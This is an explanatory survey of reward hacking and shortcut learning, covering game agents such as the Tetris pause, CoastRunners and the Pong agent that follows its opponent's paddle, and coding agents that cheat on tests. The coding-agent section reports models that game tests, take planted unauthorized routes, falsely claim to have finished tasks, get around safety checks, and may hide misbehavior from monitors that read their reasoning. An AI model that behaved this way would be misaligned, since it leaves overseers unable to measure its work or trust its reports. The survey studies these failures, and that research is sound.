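Geirhos and colleagues cite Murphy too, but they use the case to open their paragraph on reinforcement learning. They write that instead of learning to play Tetris, an algorithm "simply learned to pause the game". They don't say outright that it used reinforcement learning, but their next sentence says that systems of this kind usually do, so most readers will assume that this one did. A table in *Reward Hacking*, an online reference page, makes the error explicitly, listing the case as an "RL game" whose goal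 was to survive as long as possible. Nobody gave playfun that goal, although pausing forever would achieve it perfectly.

Playfun played Tetris badly until the screen was nearly full and paused only at the end, so it is also misleading to say that it paused instead of learning to play. The blog post *How AI Agents Cheat* similarly presents the pause as the easiest path to the program's goal and does not mention the play that came before it. Murphy says only that playfun did not unpause the game, and he doesn't say how long he left the search running, though many retellings say that the pause lasted indefinitely.

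Other programs play Tetris well, so this case doesn't show that the game is too hard for computers. *Applying Artificial Intelligence to Nintendo Tetris* describes a program that plays the game on the same console, also in an emulator, but with a scoring function written for Tetris. It gets past level 30 and reaches the highest score that the game can display. Hand-written programs, genetic algorithms (a type of evolutionary algorithm) and reinforcement learning have all contributed to good Tetris players, as Algorta and Şimşek (2019) recount in *The Game of Tetris in Machine Learning*. Playfun probably did badly because its general-purpose orderings were a poor measure of how good a position was.

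### When a reinforcement learning agent would pause

The usual research version of Tetris does not let an agent pause. In *Generalization and Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2014), for example, the agent can only move and rotate pieces on a grid of 20 rows and 10 columns. Its score is the number of rows it removes before the game ends.

Now suppose that an agent can pause and that losing carries a penalty of 1. Reinforcement learning usually gives less weight to later rewards. The agent maximizes the expected value of

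r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward t steps from now and γ, the discount factor, is slightly below 1. Let γ be 0.99, and suppose that the agent will lose in 10 steps if it plays on and will clear no more lines. The two choices are then worth

playing on: −0.99¹⁰ ≈ −0.90

pausing forever: 0

The agent does better by pausing. If it can still clear lines before it loses, it should play on only when their expected discounted reward exceeds about 0.90. A line it is certain to clear in 5 steps, with a reward of 1, is worth 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.95, so playing on is worth about 0.05, slightly more than pausing. If the line earns only 0.5, playing on is worth about −0.43, and the agent should pause.

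The agent should also never resume if V, the value of playing on, is negative. If the game stays frozen during a pause, pausing for n steps and then playing is worth 0.99ⁿV. When V is −0.90, a 100-step pause raises this to about −0.33, and a longer pause brings it still closer to zero. When V is positive, any delay reduces the value, so the agent should not pause at all.

This result depends on the penalty for losing. If the agent earns points for lines and losing has no penalty, playing on is never worth less than 0, so pausing has no advantage. A designer who wants to keep both the penalty and the pause button can subtract a small amount c from the reward for each paused step. Pausing forever then gives a return of −c/(1 − γ), or −100c, which is worse than losing in 10 steps once c exceeds about 0.009.

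An agent may not learn to pause even when pausing is the best choice. It has to try the pause button during training and stay paused long enough for its estimates to reflect the benefit. Playfun didn't need this experience because it could simulate a pause before committing to it.

Reinforcement learning agents have found similar ways to avoid a loss. *Goal Misgeneralisation* lists a 2019 reimplementation of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, applied to tic-tac-toe. The penalty for losing was as large as the reward for winning, and the agent, which was allowed to pass, learned to pass forever.

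*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a closer parallel to Murphy's program. An agent in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge stayed at the top of a ladder indefinitely because a learned reward function gave it credit for being there. In both cases, people's judgments or play had shaped an objective that rewarded waiting.

### Is the pause a shortcut?

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behavior that meets the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. If Murphy's explanation is right, the pause fits this definition and the score is at fault, because the orderings keep rising even though the program has stopped playing Tetris.

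Playfun's pause is not a shortcut in the usual sense, or by the definition that Geirhos and colleagues themselves use, because the game did not change between a successful test and a failed one. Playfun paused in the same game in which it was searching for a high score, and by its own measure the pause was the best move it had found.

A better argument for calling it a shortcut concerns learnfun, which derived the objective from data. While Murphy was playing, the game advanced as time passed, so a frame counter tracked his progress at least as well as the score did. During a pause, the counter keeps rising but the progress stops. A frame counter is therefore much like a spurious feature, and an objective that includes one fails under a change where the intended objective would still work. On this view, learnfun learned the wrong cue from the recording, and playfun then raised the objective's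 value without playing.

That argument depends on the counters having caused the pause, which Murphy did not test. It also does not apply if a programmer wrote the objective by hand to penalize losing, as in the example with the discount factor, because a good enough search would then find the pause without learning anything from data.

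## Agents that raise the score without doing the task

The program that paused Tetris relied on search, but trained agents also hack their rewards, getting a high score in a way that defeats the score's purpose. Reward hacking results from a flaw in the score. An agent that does it may read the screen perfectly and choose its actions well, so better features would not stop it and might even help it.

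### When a proxy is hackable

Designers usually can't compute what they really care about, so they reward something easier to measure, called a proxy. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. Let J(π) be the total reward that policy π can expect. The proxy is hackable if the agent has two available policies, π and π′, such that

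J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

In one example, a household robot should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner, but the reward counts only the attic.

| Policy | Proxy reward (attic only) | True reward (all rooms) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean all three rooms | 1 | 3 |
| Clean the bedroom and kitchen | 0 | 2 |
| Clean only the attic | 1 | 1 |

A robot that switches from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic raises its proxy reward from 0 to 1 but lowers its true reward from 2 to 1. Cleaning the whole house would also earn the full proxy reward, so the robot gains no proxy reward by cleaning the other rooms as well.

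Rewarding the robot for cleaning both the attic and the bedroom solves the problem if it either always cleans a given room or never does. Any change of policy that raises the proxy reward then gains at least one of those two rooms on balance and loses at most the kitchen, so the true reward can't fall. This isn't guaranteed if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the kitchen earns a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 1. Cleaning only the attic, half the time, earns 0.5 on both, so switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy reward and halves the true reward.

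Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. An agent's expected reward is a weighted sum,

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) F(s, a)

where R(s, a) is the reward for action a in state s, and F(s, a) is how often the policy takes that action in that state, with later visits discounted. If the agent can vary these frequencies freely and the two rewards weight them differently, some small adjustment will raise one sum and lower the other. Only two kinds of proxy escape: those that rank every policy exactly as the true reward does, and those that value all policies equally and so teach nothing. Considering only nearly optimal policies doesn't help. With a finite list of policies, however, a useful unhackable proxy can exist, as with the robot that doesn't act at random.

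Even if a proxy is hackable in the theorem's sense, training may never reach the policies on which it goes wrong. The definition also covers policies with a low proxy reward and a high true reward, which an optimizer is unlikely to find. Skalse and colleagues give the example of an agent learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to solve climate change on the way. Experiments are needed to find out how often agents hack their rewards in practice.

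### The boat that did not finish the race

CoastRunners is a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained with reinforcement learning to maximize the game's score. OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark, assuming the score would reflect finishing the race.

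By trial and error, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and keep knocking over the same three targets, arriving each time just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It still scored 20% higher on average than human players, and higher than a boat could by completing the course normally.

OpenAI established this by watching the agent play and comparing its scores with people's. In the post, OpenAI doesn't report how many agents it trained or how many of them found the lagoon, so the case is good evidence that agents can learn to exploit such a loophole, but it doesn't show how often they do.

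Krakovna and colleagues describe the points for targets as a shaping reward, an extra reward that designers add to guide an agent toward its goal. OpenAI, however, describes them as the game's own score. That score works well enough for people because most of them want to finish the race anyway.

### The bug in Q\*bert

In Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes to change their colors while avoiding enemies. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) used an evolution strategy instead of a standard RL algorithm to train a neural network to play an Atari version from the screen image. In each round, the program made 798 copies of the network, added random noise to each copy's roughly 1.7 million parameters and had each copy play one game. It then ranked the copies by game score alone and updated the network with a weighted average of the changes in the top 50.

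One trained network completed the first level of Q\*bert and then hopped from cube to cube, apparently at random. The game did not move on to the next round, but the cubes began to blink and the score climbed to nearly a million before time ran out. The researchers found this by watching the network play but could not explain the bug. Warren Davis, who worked on the original arcade game, said in BBC's *AI finds novel way to beat classic Q\*bert Atari video game* that the behavior did not look right. He doubted that the arcade version would do the same, so the bug may be specific to the Atari version.

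Chrabaszcz and colleagues also ran the same network 30 times from slightly different starting conditions, and it scored low in 22 of those games. The best of their three training runs averaged 263,242 points, which is about what 8 scores near a million and 22 low scores would produce. The other two runs averaged 16,673 and 5,137. The network could therefore trigger the bug repeatedly, but not reliably.

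Another of their agents raised its score without exploiting a bug. It jumped off the pyramid when an enemy was right next to it, and the enemy followed and died. The agent lost a life, but the points for the kill were enough to earn a new one. It repeated this cycle and made no further attempt to complete the level.

### The pinball table

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, examined a neural network that had learned to maximize the score in Atari Pinball and played better than people. They divided the network's output among the screen's pixels to make heatmaps of how much each pixel contributed. After the network had trained for a long time, the heatmaps highlighted a few high-scoring switches but not the flippers, the levers used to hit the ball.

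The researchers then looked at the games in which these heatmaps occurred. The agent moved the ball into a scoring switch four times to activate a multiplier. It then nudged the table so that the ball rolled back and forth over a switch indefinitely, and it never used the flippers. A real pinball machine "tilts" and stops play after a few strong shoves, but the agent stayed within the Atari software's limit.

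The heatmaps gave the first hint of the exploit, but only the games established it, since a network might ignore the flippers simply because it plays badly. Lapuschkin and colleagues discuss the agent alongside image classifiers that rely on irrelevant cues. The comparison has some merit, because an update that limited nudging would make this agent fail but not a player who used the flippers. But the agent had not misread the screen, since the switches really do give points and it could control the ball without the flippers. Its play also differed from ordinary pinball even in the unmodified game.

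### More search, more loopholes

Lehman and colleagues (2018), in *The surprising creativity of digital evolution*, collected anecdotes of this kind from researchers who work with evolutionary algorithms and artificial life. Krakovna and colleagues had gathered about 60 examples of specification gaming by 2020. These collections show how varied the behavior is, but they can't show how often it happens because they leave out the training runs that went as intended. Skalse and colleagues cite an experiment by Pan and colleagues that comes closer to measuring how often it happens. In that experiment, optimizing hand-written proxy rewards led to reward hacking in 5 of 9 settings.

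Exploits can be rare among possible policies, so a stronger search finds more of them. Suppose one policy in 10,000 exploits a bug worth more than any score possible without it, and a program tries policies at random and keeps the best. It has about a 1% chance of finding the exploit in 100 tries, but will almost certainly find it in 100,000. Real training does not try policies independently, but longer training can also make finding an exploit more likely. For example, the best Q\*bert network averaged only 8,000 points after about a fifth of the full training time.

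Krakovna and colleagues conclude that a weak algorithm may stay close to the intended behavior only because it can't find a more intricate way to earn the reward, so errors in the reward matter more as algorithms improve. The shift away from the intended behavior can also be sudden. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments in which the true reward at first rose along with the proxy, then collapsed while the proxy kept rising. Designers who checked only early training would have had good reason to trust the proxy.

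Fixing one loophole often leaves others. Krakovna and colleagues describe a task in which a robot arm had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and the reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent turned the red block upside down instead of stacking it. A designer could require the top face to be above the bottom face, but the reward would still not depend on the blue block. The designer would also have to require the two blocks to line up, which is easy to forget.

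Even a reward that counts every part of a task can give the parts the wrong weights. Suppose the cleaning robot's proxy reward is 1 for each room it cleans, but the true rewards for the attic, bedroom and kitchen are 1, 1.5 and 3. Cleaning the attic and bedroom then has a higher proxy reward than cleaning only the kitchen (2 against 1) but a lower true reward (2.5 against 3). If the true reward for the kitchen were 2, a higher proxy reward would never come with a lower true reward, as long as the robot didn't act at random.

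Other loopholes come from the simulator's physics rather than the reward formula. Krakovna and colleagues mention a simulated robot that was supposed to walk but hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. Replacing the formula with human judgments can create new loopholes, such as a learned preference for long answers in language models. In one grasping task, the agent hovered between the camera and the object, which made the human evaluator think it had grasped the object.

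### When an exploit is good play

Some unexpected strategies are simply good. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, Lapuschkin et al. and Chrabaszcz et al. both saw agents open a hole at the side of the wall and send the ball through it to score quickly. People play this way too. Krakovna et al. give the example of Move 37, which AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol. The move surprised experts and proved pivotal.

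They also argue that loopholes don't matter when researchers use a game only to test whether an algorithm can maximize a given objective. In that case, an exploit is a good sign. Lapuschkin and colleagues likewise call the nudging rational from the point of view of scoring.

That defense holds as long as nobody treats the score as evidence of anything more. The Pinball score is poor evidence that the agent could play on a real table, and the Q\*bert average is no evidence that the network could finish the later levels. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge having no objective way to separate inventive solutions from undesirable ones, since both satisfy the goal as written. The difference depends on what the designers wanted, and the game agents had little information about that beyond the screen and the score.

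### Coding agents and their tests

The defense is weaker for coding agents, which receive their tasks in writing. A coding agent is a large language model that can read files, run commands and edit programs. Developers often train these models by RL on real software problems and reward them when the finished program passes automated tests. The tests are a proxy for correct code, since an agent can also pass them by finding the expected answers or by writing code that handles only the tested cases.

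Raising the score without doing the task can make an agent's ability hard to measure. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counted it as cheating when the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy the task did not allow.

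| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. It detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup, but notes that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect the rate. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* found cheating in at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more.

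Impossible problems are a more direct test because an agent can't pass them honestly. *Section 4a*, a summary of Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, gives that model's hack rate on impossible coding problems as 37.5%, compared with 45.0% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. With a prompt that discouraged hacking, the rates fell to 20.0% for Mythos Preview and 37.5% for Opus 4.6. Rates on ordinary work, where an honest solution usually exists, could be much lower.

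Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, used a second set of tests that the agents could not see. Their 30 tasks ranged from a small file parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests checked each feature separately, and the hidden tests checked the same features in combination. The measure of reward hacking is

Δ = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

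All the leading agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. Large gaps between the two scores were more common on larger programs. The 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program length, although length predicts the gap only roughly (R² = 0.21). In one extreme case, an agent asked for a compiler wrote 2,900 lines of code that looked up memorized test inputs.

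Giving the agents more attempts did not remove the gap, and in several settings it made the worst cases worse. More capable models had smaller gaps. This is compatible with the claim that stronger optimizers find more loopholes, because a capable agent also has less need of them. An agent that isn't trying to game the score will also show a gap if it writes features that work separately but fail together. Weaker programmers are more likely to do this. Zhao and colleagues count it as reward hacking too, so part of the gap is probably bad engineering.

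Agents seem much more likely to cheat when a problem is hard. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3, three attempts at each of 20 hard problems from three large open-source projects. Gui had removed the published solutions and blocked internet access. Nearly every model still tried to find the answer instead of working it out, mostly on the hardest problems and typically after an honest attempt stalled. Gui did not count answers that a model remembered from its training.

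These searches could not raise the score, because there was nothing to find. Gui concludes that the models had learned the habit in training environments that leaked answers. This is plausible, but Gui did not train any models to test it. A persistent agent that tries everything when it is stuck might behave the same way.

A model trained on a flawed reward does not always learn to exploit it. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes an RL environment with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. The researchers found it harder than expected to get models to hack. They suspect that Qwen 3 models tend not to generalize hacking from one problem to another. In separate experiments with supervised training, GPT-OSS models generalized it much more readily.

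Some later models cheat less. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which researchers took extremely difficult security exercises and planted an easier but unauthorized route to an answer. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attempt to exploit the planted route in 55.4% of cases, while GPT-6 Astra never did. GPT-6 Astra solved the assigned problem honestly in only 1.3% of cases, so it nearly always failed instead of cheating. OpenAI had not trained it on traps like these but had penalized cheating on other tasks. On coding tasks chosen to elicit false reports, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra.

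Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, also from September, reports that the model is less likely than earlier ones to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have completed a task. The model got around safety checks in fewer than 0.01% of the internal uses Anthropic monitored, usually to finish what the user had asked for.

The zero for GPT-6 Astra comes from two planted services in one kind of exercise, and OpenAI warns against generalizing from it. OpenAI also replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with both of its models. Flags for less severe misbehavior, including reward hacking, fell from 19.46% of tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol to 13.62% with GPT-6 Astra. But GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of tasks, versus 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model showed such awareness, severe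 flags were still about 57% less common with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's monitor flagged misbehavior based on the written reasoning, where GPT-6 Astra is less likely to put incriminating information, so some of the apparent improvement may be misbehavior that the monitor missed.

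## Game agents that read the wrong cue

An agent can also fail when the score measures the task well, if part of the screen happens to predict the right action. Atari Pong has such a score, since a player gains a point by getting the ball past the opponent's paddle and loses one by missing the ball. Neural networks that easily beat the game's built-in opponent had still learned to rely on the wrong part of the screen.

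### Following the opponent's paddle

Pong is a simple version of table tennis. The agent moves the right-hand paddle up and down, and the game's own program moves the left-hand one. The first side to reach 21 points wins, so the final point difference lies between −21 and 21.

To return the ball, the agent has to move its paddle to the ball's height. But the program also keeps the opponent's paddle level with the ball, apart from a slight delay. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) had an agent press buttons at random for 100,000 frames and recorded the positions every 10 frames. The correlation between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle was 0.996. It may be lower against a skilled player, whose faster shots the opponent can't always follow.

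In training, the agent therefore acts nearly the same whether it moves to the height of the ball or to the height of the opponent's paddle, so the reward gives it little reason to prefer the ball. The paddle may also be the more available feature. Delfosse and colleagues point out that the ball flickers on the screen, which makes its position harder to read reliably.

They discovered the second rule because they had built an agent, called a SCoBot, whose decisions people can follow. It starts from a list of the objects on the screen and their positions, then computes relations between them, such as the vertical distance between two objects. A small neural network learns by RL to choose actions from these relations. Finally, the researchers convert the network into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. In Pong, the tree relied on the vertical distance between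 the two paddles and made little use of information about the ball.

The tree showed only the SCoBot's own rule, so the researchers also tested whether ordinary agents, convolutional networks that learn from the screen image, had the same weakness. These networks had averaged 16.4 points on normal Pong, but when the opponent was invisible and still playing, both kinds of agent did about as badly as random play.

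A network might fail when the opponent is hidden because the image is unfamiliar, whatever rule it had learned. A cleaner test keeps the opponent visible but makes it stand still after it returns the ball, until the agent hits the ball back. The opponent's position then no longer predicts the ball's height while the agent is trying to return it. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) found in *HackAtari* that agents trained on normal Pong fell from 16.0 points to −12.6 in this version. Agents trained on the modified version from the start reached 18.1, so the same kind of network can learn to play without the cue.

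The researchers easily repaired the SCoBot by deleting the opponent from its list of objects and retraining it. It then scored 17.5 on normal Pong, compared with 17.2 before, and could also play against an invisible opponent. Rewarding an agent for keeping its paddle level with the ball also stopped it from relying on the opponent.

Pong is a case of reading the wrong cue, because the agent can't even hit the ball when its opponent is hidden. Delfosse and colleagues describe this failure as goal misalignment and compare it to CoinRun, but the CoinRun agents that ran past the coin still moved skillfully toward something.

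### Why the heatmaps misled people

Researchers had already examined Pong agents with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most affect a network's choice. The maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, so a viewer would have concluded that the agent was watching the ball, as a person would.

The saliency maps may have been accurate. The agent could have used the ball's horizontal position to decide when to move and the opponent's paddle to decide where to go, and the maps would then highlight both objects. A saliency map shows which parts of the image matter but not what information the network takes from them. The Pinball heatmaps had looked odd because the flippers were not highlighted, but the Pong maps highlighted every object that a good player would watch.

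Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* that altering the game is the only way to expose such a shortcut in a neural network.

### Why easier games make a better test

Earlier researchers had tested trained agents on harder versions of Atari games, but an agent that fails on a harder game may have relied on a shortcut, or may have learned the right rule but lack the skill for the new difficulty. People also do worse when a game gets harder. Blüml and colleagues therefore made games easier, since someone who can cross a busy road should be able to cross it when the traffic has stopped. They count a change as a simplification if people's scores stay the same or improve.

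The source code of the Atari games isn't public, so the researchers edit the game's memory while it runs, with a tool also called HackAtari. Its first version offered 50 modifications of 16 games, and by 2025 it had more than 224 modifications of over 33 games. Making the Pong opponent stand still takes three steps:

1. Find the memory cells that hold the opponent's height. There are two, numbered 21 and 50.
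2. Work out which one controls the paddle. The game overwrites any change to cell 50 at the next step, but a change to cell 21 moves the paddle.
3. Check at every step which way the ball is moving. While it is heading for the agent, keep writing the opponent's old height back into the cell.

Other edits are simpler. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a ten-lane road, setting the cells for the cars' colors to 0 turns every car black.

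### Results on 17 games

Blüml and colleagues tested six standard RL algorithms that learn from the screen image. Four of them (DQN, C51, i-DQN and MDQN) estimate the future reward of each action, while PPO and IMPALA adjust the policy directly. Each agent had trained on 200 million frames of an original game, or about 39 days of play at normal speed. They then ran it for 30 episodes on each version of the game without further training. The tests covered 17 games with one to four modifications each. The paper lists results for 32 modifications, although it gives the total as 30 in one place.

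Every algorithm's average score fell. The researchers compared the agents with people on 15 games, using one modification of each. The table shows typical scores on the original and modified versions of six of these games.

| Game | Modification | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Opponent stands still after its shot | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Freeway | All cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
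| Breakout | Paddle and ball turned red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Space Invaders | Shields moved 3 pixels | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
| Kangaroo | No monkeys or falling coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | Different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

IMPALA held up best of the six algorithms, but it still lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 games. The algorithms differed widely on individual games. In Space Invaders, DQN's score fell from 4,173 to 1,314 when the shields moved by one pixel and to 475 when they moved by three, while PPO's score hardly changed.

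Some agents did worse than chance. After a color change in River Raid, a game about flying a jet over a river, PPO's score dropped from 16,186 to 368. An agent that pressed buttons at random scored 1,476.

The human players were volunteers recruited online. According to the appendix, 160 people finished the study and the researchers kept 128, after excluding those who had stopped playing or had technical trouble. Elsewhere the paper gives the number as 134. Each person played only one game, with 10 to 15 minutes of practice and 15 minutes each on the original and modified versions.

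People's scores rose sharply on 11 games and clearly on two more. They fell slightly on Bank Heist, where the modification added police cars that chase the player, and clearly on Ms. Pac-Man. The researchers suggest that the Ms. Pac-Man players were tired, since most of their scores had already begun to drop between practice and the first test. They also suggest that the players may have learned a safe route through the original maze that didn't work in the new one. If so, they had overfitted too, though far less than the agents.

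### Room to improve

Much of the contrast with people comes from where each side started. Blüml and colleagues measure the change in performance as

change = [(S_mod − R_mod) − (S_orig − R_orig)] / |S_orig − R_orig|

where S is the player's score and R the score of random play, on the modified and the original game. In Pong, random play scores −20.6 on both versions. PPO went from 38.6 points above random play to 5.6 above it, a change of −85%. People went from 5.4 above it to 8.4, a change of +55%. But on the modified game they finished less than three points ahead of PPO. Beginners have plenty of room to improve, while an agent close to the maximum score can hardly do anything but fall.

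The order of play also favored people. They always played the modified version last, after at least 25 minutes of practice on the original, and nobody played the original twice as a control. A sample instruction page in the paper describes the modification ("All cars are stopped"), a hint the agents did not receive.

These advantages can explain some of the human gains, but not the agents' losses, such as a network's Breakout score dropping from 391 to 4 when the paddle and ball change color.

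### Poor adaptation or a shortcut?

A large drop in score on a modified game doesn't by itself prove that an agent relied on a spurious feature. In Freeway, a sensible agent might wait for a nearby car to pass before stepping forward. If the car never moves, that agent waits forever. Its rule was reasonable in the original game, but it can't adapt to the change. The details of the modification also matter. C51 and MDQN scored close to zero when all cars were stopped, but when the cars were stopped at the edge, they scored 34 and 40, better than on the original game.

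Training new agents on the modified game can separate the explanations. If they learn to play it, the original agents' failure must come from what they learned before, not from a limit of the algorithm. *HackAtari* reports this comparison for PPO agents trained on 10 million frames.

| Game and modification | Trained and tested on original | Trained on original, tested on modified | Trained and tested on modified |
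|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent stands still | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 |
| Boxing, one arm disabled | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 |
| Kangaroo, no danger | 1,838 | 0 | 0 |
| Donkey Kong, no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 |

PPO can learn the modified versions of Pong, Ms. Pac-Man and Boxing. In Pong, the researchers also know which cue the agents used, so the case for a shortcut is strong. In Ms. Pac-Man, the agents may have memorized a path through one maze. The Boxing result is weaker evidence of a shortcut, because losing an arm makes the game harder and people's scores fell too.

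The scores of zero in Kangaroo and Donkey Kong are weak evidence of a shortcut, since agents trained on the modified versions also scored zero. People find both games easier without enemies or obstacles, but an RL agent has to find a reward by chance before it can learn from it, and these changes removed the rewards that were easy to find.

In Kangaroo, the score also rewards the wrong behavior. According to the manual, the player should climb to the top and rescue a baby kangaroo, but Delfosse and colleagues found that fighting monkeys on the way earns 4.5 times as many points as the rescue. The agents had learned to punch monkeys, and once the monkeys were gone, they had learned no other way to earn points. Something similar probably happened in Seaquest, a submarine game, where C51 fell from over 120,000 points to 0 when the researchers removed the enemies it had been shooting.

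### IMPALA's average

On average, IMPALA stayed above human level on the modified games despite its losses. "Human level" here means the score of professional game testers on the original version, and some modifications make points easier to get. For example, replacing the hero of Asterix with his friend Obelix raised the score of random play from 219 to 2,063, and IMPALA's from 3,543 to 240,218.

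IMPALA looks worse when the paper's raw scores are compared directly. It beat the volunteers on 12 of the 15 original games but on only 5 of the modified ones. The volunteers' low starting scores don't distort this comparison because it doesn't use percentages.

It's unclear why IMPALA coped better than the other five. Blüml and colleagues credit its network design in one passage and its training method in another, and they didn't vary the two separately. They describe PPO's network as simpler than IMPALA's in the main text, but as modeled on IMPALA's in the appendix. If the appendix is right, the network is a less likely explanation.

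### Agents that receive objects instead of pixels

Since the agents often depended on superficial details of the image, giving them a cleaner description of the scene might help. Blüml and colleagues tested several object-centric agents, all trained with PPO. Some received images with everything but the objects masked out. Others, including SCoBots, received lists of objects and their properties.

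These agents were much less sensitive to changes in appearance. One saw only binary masks, which mark where objects are but not their color, so its design prevented it from relying on color. It scored 259 on normal Breakout and 256 after the paddle and ball turned red.

Some of the benefit extended beyond color. When the Pong opponent stood still, two agents with masked images still scored 12 points, while ordinary PPO scored −15. SCoBots lost less than 30% of their performance on 9 of the 15 games. But an object-centric agent can still use the wrong object. The first SCoBots had a clean list of positions and still followed the opponent's paddle until the researchers removed the paddle from the list, a fix that requires knowing which object to remove.

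Changes to the game itself still caused large losses. None of the object-centric agents scored a point in Kangaroo when the enemies were removed. In the new Ms. Pac-Man maze, the agent with binary masks fell from 4,227 points to 548. One reason may be that these descriptions leave out the walls. An agent that can't see the walls has to memorize the maze, and that knowledge is useless in another maze.

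Removing one cue can also make an agent depend more on another. When the researchers swapped the two fighters' starting positions in Boxing, ordinary PPO's score fell from 99 to 57, but the score of the agent with binary masks fell from 96 to −65. The masks remove color, so that agent probably had to tell the fighters apart by where they started.

Object-centric agents also need a way to find objects. Delfosse and colleagues took object positions from the game's memory, which is almost perfectly accurate. To imitate a real detector, they hid objects 5% of the time and added random errors to the positions. Agents that used a neural network instead of a decision tree learned about as well with these changes as without them in eight of nine games, the exception being Kangaroo.

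### Rebuilding the games

Memory edits can change only what a game keeps in memory, which in Kangaroo, for example, does not include the positions of the ladders. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) rewrote more than 45 Atari games from scratch, so researchers can change any rule or picture directly in the code. The new versions also run much faster, so an agent can train on 100 million steps in under an hour on a single graphics processor.

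PPO agents trained on 15 unmodified games scored lower under most modifications of those games and occasionally higher. On several games, agents failed even when only the appearance changed and the rules stayed the same. These results extend the 2025 result to a wider range of changes, but they cover only PPO, so they don't show whether better algorithms still do worse on modified games.

In the 2025 study, the game ignored the agent's choice a quarter of the time and repeated its previous action. The *JAXtari* experiments switched this off, so their agents also trained under more predictable conditions, which may have made it easier to memorize sequences of moves. Delfosse and colleagues warn that some modifications change the objective or the best strategy, which makes a lower score hard to interpret. This warning applies to the earlier study too.

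### Scenery that tracks progress

An agent can also rely on things that, unlike the opponent's paddle, have no effect on play. *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) names this problem and illustrates it with Sonic the Hedgehog, in which the player runs through a level from left to right. Saliency maps highlighted the timer and background objects, which change as the player advances and so correlate with progress.

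They describe what the agent sees as

o = h(f(s), g_θ(s))

where s is the true state of the game, f(s) is the part of the picture that carries useful information in every level, and g_θ(s) is the part that depends on the particular level θ but has no bearing on what to do. The function h combines the two into one observation. An agent trained on only a few levels can earn a high reward by responding to g, and then fail in a new level where g is different.

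To isolate the effect, Song and colleagues built tasks in which only g changed. The rules, rewards and best actions stayed the same, so agents could not score lower on new levels because those levels were harder. Recoloring an Atari game is a similar test, but making the Pong opponent stand still is not, because it changes how the game behaves as well as how it looks.

### Copying an expert's habits

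An agent can also learn by imitation, which means supervised training to predict what an expert did in each situation. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) describe a driving program whose input includes a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. In recordings of a human driver, the light predicts braking almost perfectly, so the program can learn to brake when the light is on. A program that learns this never starts braking when it drives by itself, because the light comes on only after the brake is applied.

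The extra information from the dashboard makes the program drive worse, because with the dashboard covered it would have to learn from the road. The researchers found the same effect in Atari games, including Pong, when they displayed the expert's previous action on the screen. Experts often repeat an action for several frames, so a learner that copies the last action predicts the expert's actions accurately but plays badly. Their remedy was to let the learner find out which features caused the expert's choices, by acting in the game or questioning the expert.

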